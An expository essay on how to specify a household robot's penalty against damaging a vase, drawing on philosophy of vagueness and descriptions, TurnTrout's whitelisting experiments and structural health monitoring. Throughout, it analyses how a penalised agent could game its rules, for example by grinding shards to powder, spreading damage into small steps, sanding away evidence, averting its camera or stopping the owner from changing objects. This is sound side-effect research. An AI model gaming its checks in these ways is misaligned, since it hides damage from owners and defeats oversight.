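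That rule needs no numerical threshold, but it forbids even microscopic scratches and so might prevent the robot from washing anything. It also assumes that all damage can be ranked from least to most severe. Kennedy warns that comparisons may be less precise for words with several dimensions, such as "clever", and "damaged" is probably one, so there may be no definite answer to whether three small chips are worse than one long crack.

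Degree theorists hold that a sentence can be partly true. Suppose a vase is made of a million grains, and "the vase is intact" is true to degree 1 when no grains are missing, 0.5 when half a million are missing and 0 when all are missing. Each step of the argument removes one grain and lowers the sentence's degree of truth by a millionth. On one common version of the theory, the claim "if the vase was intact before losing this grain, it is still intact afterwards" is true to degree 0.999999, which explains why people accept each step. After a million steps, the small losses add up and "the vase is intact" is completely false.

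The natural rule is a penalty that grows with the damage, such as β · D(v), where β is again the weight. The designer no longer has to say where damage begins, but must assign a number to every chip and crack. Critics of the theory that truth comes in degrees see little reason why a sentence should be true to degree 0.62 rather than 0.63, and a designer could fairly raise the same objection to a chip's damage score.

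A designer can use a graded penalty without believing that truth has degrees. In Kennedy and McNally's account, a vase can be more or less damaged, but "the vase is damaged" is still either true or false. The penalty depends only on how damaged the vase is.

### Putting damage on a scale

A graded penalty requires a scale, and anyone designing a scale from 0 to 1 must decide, among other things, what the numbers measure. Kennedy and McNally observe that adjectives formed from verbs can often be measured in several ways. A "much admired" politician may have many admirers or a few very devoted ones. A "badly damaged" vase may have many chips, one deep crack or a large piece missing. A scale based on the weight of missing clay would give the unseen hairline crack a score of 0, because no clay is missing.

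Such a scale also needs a shape to compare the vase with. If the designer uses a standard vase with a smooth rim, the vase the potter made with a notch gets the same score as the chipped one. If the designer uses each vase's original shape, the notched vase scores 0, but the robot has to know what that shape was.

A designer also has to decide where the damage scale ends. Kennedy and McNally use words like "completely" to test whether a scale has an upper end. A connection can be completely severed, but "completely damaged" sounds odd, which suggests that the word "damaged" doesn't fix a point of maximum damage. If the designer assigns 1, the top of the scale, to a shattered vase, there is no higher number for grinding the pieces to powder.

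The calculations below use illustrative damage values of 0.01 for a hairline crack, 0.04 for a small chip and 1 for a shattered vase.

### Twenty small knocks

Suppose a designer considers very small knocks negligible and penalises the robot only when a single action causes damage of 0.05 or more. The robot washes the vase twenty times and knocks it against the tap each time, adding 0.04. No knock reaches the cut-off, so the robot never receives a penalty. But the small steps add up, as in the sorites argument. The total damage is 20 × 0.04 = 0.8, and by then most people would call the vase a wreck.

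The cut-off could apply to total damage instead. The robot then receives its penalty at the second knock, when the total reaches 0.08. If the penalty is a single deduction, the remaining eighteen knocks add no further penalty. The table compares both cut-offs with a graded penalty of 50 times the total damage, which the robot receives once, at the end of the period.

| | After 1 knock | After 2 knocks | After 20 knocks |
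|---|---|---|---|
| Total damage | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| 20 points for each knock of 0.05 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 points once total damage reaches 0.05 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 50 points × total damage | 2 | 4 | 40 |

Measuring total damage works only if the robot keeps the same baseline. If each wash is a new command and the robot takes the vase's current condition as its baseline, every wash adds only 0.04 and the second cut-off fails in the same way as the first. The graded penalty still works in this case, because 2 points for each of twenty separate washes still adds up to 40.

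The total penalty is the same however the damage is divided, because the penalty is proportional to damage. If it were instead 50 times the square of the damage, a robot would lose 32 points for doing 0.8 damage all at once, but only 0.08 points for each separate knock of 0.04, or 1.6 points for all twenty. The robot could therefore reduce its penalty by doing the same damage in small stages. Among penalties that increase with damage, only a proportional one prevents this without making damage in stages more heavily penalized than the same damage done at once.

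### How many moves a chip is worth

A proportional penalty counts accumulated damage but doesn't necessarily prevent it. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per move, as in the gridworlds, and a hurried wash saves three moves but chips the vase by 0.04. The penalty for the chip is 0.04β. With β at 50, that is 2 points, so the robot gains 1 point overall by hurrying, and it will hurry at every wash. After twenty washes, it has saved 60 moves and lost 40 points to penalties, and the damage to the vase has reached 0.8.

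The robot prefers the careful wash only when 0.04β is greater than 3, so β must be above 75. In general, the robot prefers to cause damage when doing so saves more moves than β times the damage. The next table shows the penalty for each kind of damage, measured in moves.

| Weight β | Hairline crack (0.01) | Small chip (0.04) | Shattered vase (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25 moves | 1 move | 25 moves |
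| 50 | 0.5 moves | 2 moves | 50 moves |
| 100 | 1 move | 4 moves | 100 moves |
| 500 | 5 moves | 20 moves | 500 moves |

At a weight of 100, the robot would walk a long way around a vase to avoid shattering it but still accept a hairline crack to save two moves. Raising the weight protects the vase from smaller harms and makes the robot more reluctant to touch it. If a careful wash causes wear of 0.001 and a clean vase is worth 5 points more than the effort of washing it, the robot stops washing it once the weight β is above 5,000.

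The result also depends on how often the robot is penalized. If it chips a vase by 0.04 and then makes ten more moves, a penalty after every move, as in the small room, counts that chip eleven times, but counts the same chip only once if it happens on the last move. A robot that must risk damaging the vase therefore has a reason to take that risk at the end of the job, although the owner has no reason to care when the chip appears.

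A designer could combine a proportional penalty with a firm limit on total damage, say 0.10. The robot could then knock the vase twice, bringing the damage to 0.08, but would have to refuse any action it expected to cause a third knock, since that would bring the total to 0.12. The limit is still a cut-off that someone has to choose. It also has to cover the robot's whole time in the house, not just one job, so the robot needs a record of the vase's condition on the day it arrived.

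## What the rule says when only shards are left

If a shattered vase already has the top score for damage, the score can't rise when the robot grinds the shards to powder. By then there may be no vase left to score. A rule about intact vases can then be true, false or neither, depending on how the designer phrased it.

### A room with no vases

Suppose the designer writes one condition for the whole house: "every vase is intact". In standard logic this means

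∀x (vase(x) → intact(x))

or, for anything x, if x is a vase then x is intact. A single broken vase makes the condition false. A room without vases contains nothing that could make it false, so there it is true. Logicians call such a statement *vacuously* true. Programming languages follow the same convention: Python's "all" function returns True for an empty list.

This gives a robot a bad incentive after an accident. Suppose it has shattered the only vase, and the shards still count as a broken vase. The designer checks the condition at the end of the job and subtracts 20 points if it is false. Grinding up the shards and sweeping away the powder takes five moves, and each move loses 1 point. The robot loses 20 points if it leaves the shards and 5 if it grinds them up, so it destroys pieces that the owner could have glued back together. Counting broken vases, as Shah and colleagues do, has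 the same flaw, because the count rises from zero to one when the vase shatters and returns to zero when the pieces become powder.

Checking the condition after every action catches the accident, because the room briefly contains a broken vase. But a robot that drops the vase into an industrial crusher passes even this check if its model treats the crushing as one action. The vase is intact before that action and no longer exists after it, so the check never finds a broken vase.

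### "The vase" when there isn't one

An owner with one vase would more naturally say "the vase is intact". Philosophers disagree about what such a sentence means when nothing fits the description. Bertrand Russell analysed it as three claims, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists in its article on descriptions. Applied to the vase, they are:

- There is a vase.
- At most one thing is a vase.
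- Everything that is a vase is intact.

The last claim is the condition from the empty room, and it is still vacuously true after the robot grinds up the vase. "At most one thing is a vase" is also true. But "there is a vase" is false, and one false claim is enough to make the whole sentence false, as *Russell on Definite Descriptions* shows for Russell's own example, the present king of France. On this account, a robot that must keep "the vase is intact" true can't succeed by destroying the vase.

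However, the designer has to be careful with the word "not". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on Russell's view, a description can fall inside or outside a negation. "The vase is not intact" can mean that there is exactly one vase and it isn't intact, which is false of a room full of powder. It can also mean that it is not the case that there is exactly one vase and it is intact, which is true of that room. A penalty that applies when "the vase is not intact" is true therefore covers the powdered vase only on the second reading.

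P. F. Strawson rejected Russell's analysis and held that someone who says "the vase is intact" presupposes, rather than asserts, that there is a vase. If there is none, the sentence is neither true nor false. PhilPapers' *presuppositional account of descriptions* notes that this is plausible for "the King of France is bald" but much less so for "the King of France is sitting in that chair". The same contrast appears with vases. If someone points at a bare shelf and says "the vase is on that shelf", the sentence seems plainly false, even if the vase no longer exists.

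A designer who follows Strawson must decide what the robot does when a condition has no truth value. The database language SQL contains both answers. A CHECK constraint, which limits what users may enter in a table, rejects an entry only if the condition is false, so it accepts an entry when the condition is unknown. A WHERE clause, which selects rows from a table, keeps a row only if the condition is true, so it leaves the row out when the condition is unknown. If the robot's rule works like a CHECK constraint, the robot may grind the vase to powder.

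Russell's requirement that there be only one vase causes a problem in a house with two vases. "The vase is intact" is then false before the robot does anything, and grinding up either vase makes it true. Ramachandran (2008), in *Descriptions and Presuppositions*, states Russell's theory with a restriction that avoids this problem by requiring only that exactly one vase meet some further condition supplied by the context. The owner might mean the vase in the hall. The robot has to identify that vase before it starts work, because otherwise it could grind up the vase in the hall and put the other one there.

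### Naming, existence and counting

A designer could avoid descriptions by giving each vase a name, such as v₁, and requiring intact(v₁). Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb works this way, since it protects each vase that was intact at the start. Whether the robot has broken the rule then depends on what the model does with v₁ after the vase is gone. Many planners treat any fact not on record as false. If the planner deletes every fact about v₁, then intact(v₁) is false and the robot has broken the rule. But broken(v₁) is also false, so a robot whose rule is "never make broken(v₁) true" has obeyed it. A rule that names each vase also doesn't cover any vase the owner buys next week.

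Requiring of each vase that it exists and is intact, as in "v₁ exists and is intact", closes the gap. Requiring only that "there is a vase, and every vase is intact" is not enough in a house with three vases, because the robot can shatter one, grind up the pieces and still satisfy the condition with the other two.

The condition can also count intact vases, rather than broken ones, without identifying individual vases. If there were three intact vases at the start, there must be at least three at the end. This condition doesn't distinguish the owner's vase from an identical replacement, and it becomes false if the owner gives a vase away.

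The table compares these conditions for a house with three sound vases, in which the robot shatters v₁ and then grinds up its shards. It again assumes that a heap of shards counts as a broken vase.

| Condition | v₁ in shards | v₁ ground to powder |
|---|---|---|
| Every vase is intact | False | True |
| There are no broken vases | False | True |
| There is a vase, and every vase is intact | False | True |
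| v₁ exists and is intact | False | False |
| At least three vases are intact | False | False |

### Breaking a vase to have fewer options

A robot can have a reason to destroy a vase even if the vase isn't in its way. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising a robot's influence over its surroundings, so that a cleaning robot would not bring a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it never meant to use the water there. They discussed measuring this influence by *empowerment*, the most information that an agent's choice of actions can carry about the future state. But they warned that a simple penalty on empowerment could reward the agent for destroying a vase, because the agent would then no longer have the option of breaking it and its empowerment would fall.

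The small room, which has fifteen cells, shows why. If the effects of actions are certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the robot can reach. Given enough moves and the option of standing still, the robot can finish in any of the fourteen free cells with the vase unbroken, or in any of the fifteen cells with it broken. That makes 29 states, or 4.86 bits. Once the vase is broken, only fifteen states remain, or 3.91 bits. Breaking the vase therefore cuts the robot's empowerment by almost one bit, and its penalty falls accordingly.

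The measure also doesn't reflect how much is at stake. Amodei and colleagues point out that a button that cuts the power to a million houses adds only one bit. Similarly, a museum piece and a jam jar in the same cell would each contribute 0.95 bits.

### What the clay survives

The condition "v₁ exists and is intact" requires the designer to know whether v₁ names the vase or the clay it is made of. Philosophers call the relation between the two *material constitution*. In the standard example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Material Constitution*, a sculptor buys a lump of clay on Monday and names it Lump, then shapes it into a statue on Tuesday and names the statue David. Lump existed on Monday and David did not, and Lump could survive being squashed but David could not, even though the sculptor seems to be holding only one thing. Philosophers say that Lump and David have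 different *persistence conditions*, which are the conditions under which a thing would continue to exist.

If a single object can't both survive squashing and not survive it, Lump and David must be two objects in the same place. Many philosophers find that hard to accept. One way to avoid it is to say that "statue" describes a phase in the life of the clay, as "child" describes a phase in the life of a person. On this view, when the clay is squashed, it stops being a statue, but nothing ceases to exist.

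Grinding up a one-kilogram vase leaves about a kilogram of powder. If v₁ names the vase, it no longer exists, but if v₁ names the material, it still exists and the robot fails the rule only because the rule says "intact". A camera can't show which one v₁ names, because the vase and its material look exactly alike. The designer can avoid relying on either answer by requiring that v₁ exist, be a vase and be intact.

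In *Constitution*, Sider describes a more radical position, the just-matter theory, on which the only objects are quantities of matter. Smashing a vase then destroys nothing, since the same matter still exists, only rearranged. A robot that understood the world this way could smash any vase without violating the rule "don't destroy anything".

Shards fall between the clear cases of a chipped vase and one ground to powder. Aristotle distinguished accidental changes, which a thing survives, from essential changes, which it doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity over time* (2008) gives painting a house as an example of an accidental change and burning it to ashes as an essential one. Chipping a vase is like painting the house, and grinding it to powder is like burning the house down. But a museum might catalogue forty fragments as a vase, while a householder would throw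 them away. If the designer agrees with the householder that the fragments are no longer a vase, "every vase is intact" is already true when the shards hit the floor, so the robot doesn't need to grind them to satisfy the rule.

### Measuring how far the particles move

A designer might try to avoid these questions by measuring how much matter moves. Arbital's *Low impact*, an online encyclopedia article about AI systems designed to avoid large side effects, considers adding up how far all atoms are expected to be from where they would have been if the agent had done nothing. A rough version for one room multiplies the mass moved by the distance. The figures below are illustrative.

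| Event | Mass × distance |
|---|---|
| A flake of 1 gram falls 1 metre from the rim | 0.001 kg·m |
| A 1-kilogram vase shatters, and its pieces land 1 metre away on average | 1 kg·m |
| The robot carries the vase 3 metres to the sink | 3 kg·m |
| The robot opens a window, and 60 kilograms of air shift by 1 metre | 60 kg·m |

On this measure, carrying the vase safely to the sink is three times as bad as smashing it. This is because breaking a vase changes how its parts hold together, which can happen without the parts moving far. A hairline crack may move them by less than a millimetre.

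In *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, raises two further objections. First, the measure treats breaking a vase and saving one alike, since catching a falling vase changes the positions of its particles as much as knocking it down would. Second, random events elsewhere in the universe would outweigh anything that happens in the room. Arbital makes a similar point about the weather. If any action eventually moves every molecule in the atmosphere, the measure gives the agent no reason to prefer a gentle action to a violent one.

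Arbital also describes a failure that closely resembles the empty room. If the agent comes to believe that there are no atoms, only quarks, a penalty that adds up the movements of atoms has nothing to add up and returns zero. The agent could then do anything without a penalty, even though only its theory of physics had changed.

### A list of permitted changes

TurnTrout's own proposal, *whitelisting*, penalises changes to objects instead of testing a condition on the final state. The designer supplies a list of permitted changes, such as "dirty plate → clean plate", and the robot is penalised for every other change. The robot can also learn the list from examples, such as videos of people doing acceptable things. The designer doesn't need to add an entry for vases, because "vase → shards" and "vase → powder" are not on the list and the robot therefore avoids both by default.

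The method has four steps:

1. The robot divides what it perceives into separate objects.
2. For each object it keeps a probability for every class the object might belong to, such as 0.5 for chair, 0.3 for phone and 0.2 for computer.
3. After each action it compares the new probabilities with the old ones.
4. It subtracts a penalty from its reward in proportion to the probability that has moved from one class to another along a route not on the list.

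Each entry on the list covers a change in one direction only, so a designer can permit "shards → vase" for a robot that repairs things and still penalise "vase → shards". The robot also no longer gains anything by grinding the shards into powder to destroy the evidence. The penalty for the break applies when the vase breaks, and grinding the shards is another unlisted change with its own penalty.

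A missing entry makes the robot less useful but not more dangerous. If nobody has listed "dirty vase → clean vase", the robot won't wash the vase. TurnTrout suggests that the robot could notice when one unlisted change is blocking many otherwise good plans and ask a person for permission to add it. Arbital describes the opposite case, a blacklist of things the agent must not disturb, which becomes less reliable if the agent gains the ability to affect things that nobody thought to include.

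### The gridworld test

TurnTrout tested the idea in 100 randomly generated gridworlds of up to five by five cells. One agent used ordinary Q-learning, which learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action in each state. The other used Q-learning with a whitelist. Both agents received a reward for reaching the goal quickly but no explicit penalty for breaking objects.

A real robot would need an image classifier to recognise objects, so TurnTrout simulated an imperfect one. Its confidence in an object's true class was a random number with an average of 0.8. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the number varied, ranged from 0 to 0.175 in steps of 0.025. The whitelist agent used a statistical correction to estimate how much of each apparent change was noise.

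The ordinary agent broke more than 80 objects, and the whitelist agent broke almost none. At reasonable levels of noise, the whitelist agent completed every level without a side effect. As the noise increased, it failed some levels, up to about 10 out of 100, while the ordinary agent failed none. Noise may have made harmless moves look like forbidden changes, in which case the extra caution kept the whitelist agent from completing some levels.

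This is good evidence that the method can prevent a clear break without a rule written for that object. The test gives no evidence about lesser damage, because it counted each object as either broken or not. The calculation gives a very different result for a chip.

### Why a chip costs almost nothing

Suppose the robot's classifier has three classes: vase, shards and jug. The next table gives illustrative probabilities for one object before an accident, after the object shatters, and after it loses a chip. The last row uses a weight of 20 points per unit of probability that moves.

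| | Before | After shattering | After a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| Shards | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Jug | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Probability that moved | – | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Penalty | – | 18 points | 0.4 points |

When the vase shatters, 0.87 moves from "vase" and 0.03 from "jug" to "shards". When the vase is chipped, only 0.02 leaves "vase", because a chipped vase still looks very much like a vase. If a hurried wash saves three moves at 1 point each, the robot gains 2.6 points after the penalty by hurrying and chipping the rim. A shift of 0.02 is also less than the standard deviation at the lowest nonzero noise level in TurnTrout's test, so a correction for noise might remove the penalty entirely.

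The designer could add a class for chipped vases. If the chip then moves 0.75 of the classifier's probability from "vase" to "chipped vase", the penalty is 15 points, almost as much as for shattering the vase. The penalty depends on how sure the classifier is that the class has changed, not on how bad the change is. The designer would also have to decide how large a chip must be for a vase to count as chipped. In the comments on the post, TurnTrout raised the same problem against a rival method, in which the designer lists the features that an agent may change, using the example of a door slightly ajar.

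### Whitelisting without classes

TurnTrout also sketched a version that removes the boundaries between classes. The robot represents each object as a point in a *latent space*, a set of coordinates that a neural network learns from data. If the network has learned well, similar objects lie close together. The whitelist then consists of pairs of points, each recording where an object began and ended in a permitted change. For an observed change from z₁ to z₂, the penalty depends on

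Dissimilarity(z₁, z₂) = min [ d(z₁, z_start) + d(z₂, z_end) ]

where d is the ordinary straight-line distance and the minimum runs over all the pairs (z_start, z_end) on the whitelist. The formula finds the permitted change that most resembles the observed one and measures how far apart their starting points and end points are.

In an example space with two coordinates, a dirty vase lies at (0, 0), a clean vase at (1, 0), a clean chipped vase at (1, 0.2) and clean shards at (1, 5). The whitelist contains only washing, which moves a vase from (0, 0) to (1, 0).

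- A careful wash scores 0 + 0 = 0.
- A wash that chips the vase scores 0 + 0.2 = 0.2.
- A wash that shatters the vase scores 0 + 5 = 5.

The penalty now rises with the damage, without anyone having to define a chip. But its size depends on where the network places chipped vases, and a network that learned to tell vases from chairs may not place chipped vases far from whole ones, since that task doesn't require it. TurnTrout wrote that the idea that nearby points correspond to similar objects was reasonable but needed further investigation.

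The formula can also give the same chip two different scores. Suppose the robot chips the vase without washing it, moving it from (0, 0) to (0, 0.2). The nearest permitted change still ends at the clean vase, so the score is √(1² + 0.2²), or about 1.02. This is about five times the chip's score during the wash, because it also includes the distance from dirty to clean.

Permitting one change can also lower the penalty for changes to other objects. A commenter asked how a robot that had learned to turn red tiles blue would treat other colours, and TurnTrout replied that listing one painting job might lower the penalty for others, though not to zero. Similarly, a kitchen robot with "egg → broken egg" on its list might receive a lower penalty for breaking a vase, if its network represents thin white vases as similar to eggs.

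### One vase and thirty shards

Whitelisting assumes that the robot can divide the world into separate objects and follow each of them over time. Many object-based systems start from a similar picture. Stella and Loguinov (2024), in *QORA*, which concerns a program that learns how objects in simple environments behave, define a state as a set of objects, each belonging to a class such as player, wall or door. When a vase shatters, one member of the set disappears and perhaps thirty new ones appear. The penalty then depends on which of the new objects the robot connects with the old vase:

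- If it connects none of them, it records that a vase has gone and thirty unfamiliar objects have arrived. No object has changed class, so the penalty is zero.
- If it connects only the largest shard, it records one change from vase to shard and loses 18 points, as before.
- If it connects all thirty, it records thirty such changes and loses 540 points.

TurnTrout recognised the danger of the first outcome. A robot has to distinguish an object that has vanished from one that has only left the camera's view. Otherwise it could start something harmful, look away, and find a "new" object when it looks back. Tracking broken objects in video is itself a research problem.

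Even with a perfect tracker, whitelisting would leave some harm unpenalised. It penalises grinding the shards, which changes their class, but not throwing them away, since they are still shards, even though the owner can then no longer glue the vase. TurnTrout thought it unclear whether whitelisting should penalise moving objects at all.

### Changes in belief and changes in the vase

The penalty depends on the robot's beliefs, which can change even when the vase doesn't. Suppose the robot sees a distant object and assigns a probability of 0.6 to "vase" and 0.4 to "jug". It moves closer and becomes certain the object is a jug. Unless the robot attributes the shift to noise, 0.6 has moved from "vase" to "jug", as if the robot had turned a vase into a jug. A commenter on the post pointed out that an agent with this kind of penalty may try to learn as little as possible. TurnTrout accepted the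 concern but saw it as part of the wider problem of how to make agents want accurate beliefs.

The correction for noise creates the opposite problem, because the vase can change without a penalty. If a robot wears down the rim so slowly that the probability of "vase" falls by 0.01 at each step, the correction may filter out every step as noise, even though 87 such steps take the probability from 0.90 to 0.03. TurnTrout acknowledged that an agent could avoid the penalty by spreading a forbidden change over a long time. Without the correction, the 87 small shifts would add up to 0.87, and the penalty would be nearly as large as for a sudden break.

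The same commenter pointed out that a penalty covering only the immediate effects of each action gives the agent no reason to prevent delayed damage, such as all the vases falling over after it has finished.

The robot's beliefs shift in the same way no matter who causes a change. When the owner drills a hole in the vase to make a lamp, the robot sees an unlisted change from vase to lamp and incurs a penalty, so it has a reason to stop the owner. TurnTrout called an agent *clingy* if it tries to prevent other people's effects as well as its own, and admitted that whitelisting agents were clingy. In the worst case, the easiest way to avoid penalties might be to lock every object away so that nobody could change it. One partial remedy is to penalise only changes that happen more often than they would have if the robot had done nothing. But if the owner decides to make a lamp only because the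 robot has cleared the workbench, the robot still incurs a penalty.

### The floor that became tiles

A whitelist also depends on how the robot divides the world into objects, and that can change as the robot learns. TurnTrout gives the example of a tiled floor. At first the robot sees the floor as one object. Prising up the tiles would turn "floor" into "tiles", a change that is not on the whitelist, so the robot leaves the floor alone. Later it comes to see the floor as many separate tiles. If it now prises one up, it is still a tile, so no object has changed class and the robot gets no penalty.

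AI safety researchers call this kind of problem an *ontological crisis*. An agent's *ontology* is how it divides the world into kinds of things. The crisis occurs when the agent adopts a new ontology in which its old goals or rules no longer clearly apply. TurnTrout thought it would be hard to prove that a whitelist keeps its meaning through such a change, even if someone could work out which old objects correspond to which new ones.

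The same could happen with a vase that the owner has glued together from twelve pieces. A robot that sees one vase will avoid turning it into shards, but a robot with a better camera might see twelve pieces of pottery held together by glue. If this robot pulls them apart, each is still a piece of pottery.

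## Glued and replaced vases, and the role of history

The seams on a glued vase show that it once broke, but other vases carry less evidence of their past. If a chipped vase and a vase made with a notch look the same to a robot, it can't tell from their current appearance which one is damaged. The same problem arises when a repair is invisible or a copy has replaced the original.

### Two vases with the same rim

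Suppose a robot's model records the shape, colour and weight of each vase, and two vases each have a gap six millimetres wide in the rim. One had a smooth rim until somebody knocked it against a tap. The potter cut the gap in the other before firing it, as a rest for a single stem. An argument against treating "intact" as a fact about the recorded state then runs as follows:

1. The two vases have the same entries for every feature the model records.
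2. One vase has lost a piece since it left the kiln, and the other hasn't.
3. The vase that lost a piece is chipped, and the other is intact.
4. If the recorded features determined whether a vase is intact, two vases with the same entries would both be intact or both not.

So the recorded features don't determine whether a vase is intact. Let φ(v) be the recorded features of vase v, and let f be a test that reads only those features. If φ(a) = φ(b), then f(φ(a)) = f(φ(b)), so f can't return "chipped" for a and "intact" for b.

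Training the test on more vases doesn't help if it still uses the same features. If 90 of every 100 vases with this kind of gap are chipped and potters made the other 10 that way, the best test classifies all 100 as chipped and is wrong about 10.

The claim that the entries match is the easiest to attack. A chip exposes rough, bare clay, while glaze usually covers a notch that the potter cut before firing. If the model had an entry for bare clay at the rim, it could tell these two vases apart. The missing flake may also be lying in the sink, and it will fit only the chipped vase.

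However, a potter who knocks a piece out of a finished rim on purpose also leaves bare clay. And a robot that loses points when a final inspection finds a rough edge can remove the evidence by sanding the edge smooth and washing the flake down the drain. The vase then passes as one made with a notch, although the sanding has removed more of it.

Philosophers would make the case harder by supposing that the two vases match down to the last molecule. Donald Davidson pointed out that a burn is sunburn only if the sun caused it, so two people can have skin in the same condition although only one is sunburnt. If "chipped" depends on history in the same way, even a perfect scanner could not find the difference by examining the vases.

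Someone could instead argue that the two vases are either both intact or both not intact. If "intact" means "able to do its job", both are intact, because both hold flowers. If it means "has a complete circular rim", neither is. Both definitions depend only on a vase's present state, but they give odd results. The first allows the robot to chip every rim in the house as long as the vases still hold flowers, while the second implies that the vase the potter made with an incomplete rim was already damaged when it was sold.

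### Adding the past to the state

A designer can also accept the whole argument and change the model by adding a fluent, lostPiece(v), that becomes true when v loses a piece and never becomes false again. The two vases then have different entries, and a program can look up whether each one is intact. So "intact" can still be a state predicate, but the argument proves that the state must then include some record of the past, which somebody has to make and keep accurate.

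For anything that happened before the robot arrived, the evidence would be the owner's memory, old photographs or the seller's description. After that, it would come mostly from sensors. Suppose the robot chips the rim in 1 wash out of 100. Its sensor detects 9 chips out of 10 and gives a false alarm in 2% of harmless washes. In 1,000 washes:

- there are 10 chips, and the sensor detects 9 of them;
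- there are 990 harmless washes, and the sensor gives about 20 false alarms.

Fewer than a third of the 29 alarms are correct. Since lostPiece(v) never becomes false again, each false alarm leaves an unchipped vase marked as chipped unless a person checks the rim and corrects the entry.

The robot also shouldn't be the only one to control the entry. If it loses points whenever lostPiece(v) becomes true, it has a reason to point its camera elsewhere while it washes. A separate camera above the sink would remove that reason, at least for damage that a camera can see.

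### Damage as a comparison between two states

Engineers face a similar problem in structural health monitoring, which uses sensors to find damage in structures such as bridges and aircraft. Farrar and Worden (2006) define damage as "changes introduced into a system that adversely affect its current or future performance". They add that the concept is "not meaningful without a comparison between two different states of the system".

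The engineers' definition requires both a change and some harm to performance, so a loss of clay is not enough by itself. The potter's notch isn't damage because it is not a change to the finished vase. The hairline crack does no harm today, but it counts because it makes the vase easier to break and the definition includes "future" performance. The word "adversely" excludes dusting, and perhaps also a chip that makes no difference to how well the vase works.

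The comparison also doesn't need an undamaged starting point. Farrar and Worden describe the earlier state as "often undamaged", which allows for a vase that was already cracked when the robot arrived. *A Summary Review of Vibration-Based Damage Identification Methods* (Doebling, Farrar and Prime, 1998) gives almost the same definition but adds that the change may be intentional. Its example is an anti-aircraft missile, which people fire to damage its target.

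In 2007 Worden, Farrar and two colleagues made the idea one of their "fundamental axioms" for the field. UC San Diego lists it as "The assessment of damage requires a comparison between two system states." This axiom is easier to dispute than the earlier sentence because it is about how people find damage, not what damage means.

*Discussion about the Axioms of Structural Health Monitoring* disputes the axiom that assessing damage requires comparing two states of a system, which Dixit calls the most controversial axiom of all. Dixit points out that a shopper can reject a bad tomato without having seen it in better condition, and it may never have been in better condition. Railway workers tap a rail and judge from the sound whether it is damaged, without a recording of that rail when it was new. Dixit also cites a method that finds damage in a beam from the way the beam curves. Worden and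 his colleagues had replied that this method relies on an implicit baseline, the standard theory of how a sound beam bends. Dixit answers that knowing how beams behave is different from having a second state to compare.

Dixit is right about detection, since no one needs an earlier photograph to see that a heap of shards was once a vase. One of Dixit's examples is weaker because it describes the vibration of a damaged structure in terms of the vibrations of the undamaged one, which looks very much like using a baseline.

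Dixit then removes the comparison from the definition itself. Under this proposal, damage is any part of a structure's state that harms its performance, and the state consists of materials, geometry and supports "frozen at an instant of time". The chipped vase and the notched vase have the same geometry, so either both are damaged or neither is. A vase that came out of the kiln too warped to stand would also be damaged, although nothing has happened to it since.

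That may suit a bridge inspector, who has to decide whether traffic can cross and may not care why a beam is weak. A rule against breaking vases is about what the robot does, and a vase that came out of the kiln warped doesn't show that the robot broke the rule. Farrar and Worden's definition fits this rule better, even if the robot can often recognise the damage from a single look.

### When a comparison misleads

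Comparing a vase with its earlier condition is hard because measurements can change for reasons other than damage. In *The Past, Present and Future of Structural Health Monitoring*, Farrar, Dervilis and Worden (2025) describe an undamaged bridge whose main pattern of bending looked different at 10:00 a.m. and 5:30 p.m. because the sun had warmed one side and then the other. Marine growth caused a similar problem on offshore oil platforms in the 1970s and 1980s, according to Doebling and colleagues, by making the platforms heavier and changing how they vibrated.

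Real damage can also leave a measurement almost unchanged. In tests on a bridge on Interstate 40 in the United States, engineers reduced the stiffness at the centre of a main girder by 96.4%. Doebling and colleagues report no significant fall in the frequencies at which the bridge vibrated. A robot that taps a vase and listens might mistake a vase half full of water for a damaged one, or miss a chip that barely affects the sound.

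Comparing the owner's vase with an undamaged one from the same factory may not reliably show whether it is damaged. Farrar and colleagues warn that even structures built to the same design often differ too much for such comparisons, for example because of variations in manufacturing. A thin patch in the glaze of the owner's vase could look like wear if the other vase has none.

A repair also changes what a structure should be compared with. Farrar and colleagues write that a repaired structure "is now in a new normal condition". If its monitoring system keeps the old baseline, the repair itself may set off an alarm. *Adaptive SHM Methodology to Accommodate Ageing, Maintenance and Repair* (Kessler and Agrawal, 2007) lists new repairs among the reasons such systems give more false alarms over time, and proposes a system that adapts to these changes.

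An adaptive baseline would help a robot protect a glued vase, because once the robot has recorded the seams as normal, it can notice a new crack beside them. But if that is the only baseline, the robot can break the vase, glue it and record the result as normal, leaving no evidence of the accident in the model. A designer could keep one record of the vase's latest condition, for finding new damage, and another of its condition on the day the robot arrived, for measuring all the changes since.

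### "Never broken" and "intact at the end"

Suppose the robot drops the vase on Tuesday and glues it on Wednesday, and the owner comes home on Thursday. The robot has violated the rule "never break the vase", which works like dont-disturb, but it may have obeyed "the vase must be intact when I get home", which works like restore.

Temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, makes the difference exact. The symbol □ means "now and at every later moment" and ◇ means "now or at some later moment". Let *last* be true only in the final state. Three possible rules are:

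- **Never broken:** □ ¬broken(v)
- **Intact at the end:** ◇ (last ∧ intact(v))
- **Mended after any break:** □ (broken(v) → ◇ intact(v))

A stricter version of the rule against breaking is □ intact(v), since a chipped vase might be neither broken nor intact.

Planning software can use rules of this kind. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, extended PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, so that users can constrain the states a plan passes through as well as its goals. A valid plan must satisfy the strong constraints, while the soft ones affect only how good the plan is. Planning.wiki gives the example of a lorry that may visit each place at most once. If a designer applied "at most once" to broken(v), the robot could break and mend the vase once but not break it again.

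Computer scientists would call "never broken" a *safety property*. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) informally describes this as a requirement that some "bad thing" does not happen while a program runs. Lecture slides on their earlier paper, *Defining Liveness*, add that the bad thing is "irremediable" and that someone can recognise it at an identifiable point, which for the vase is the moment it breaks. "Irremediable" applies to the sequence of events, since the robot may be able to repair the vase but can't make it true that the vase never broke.

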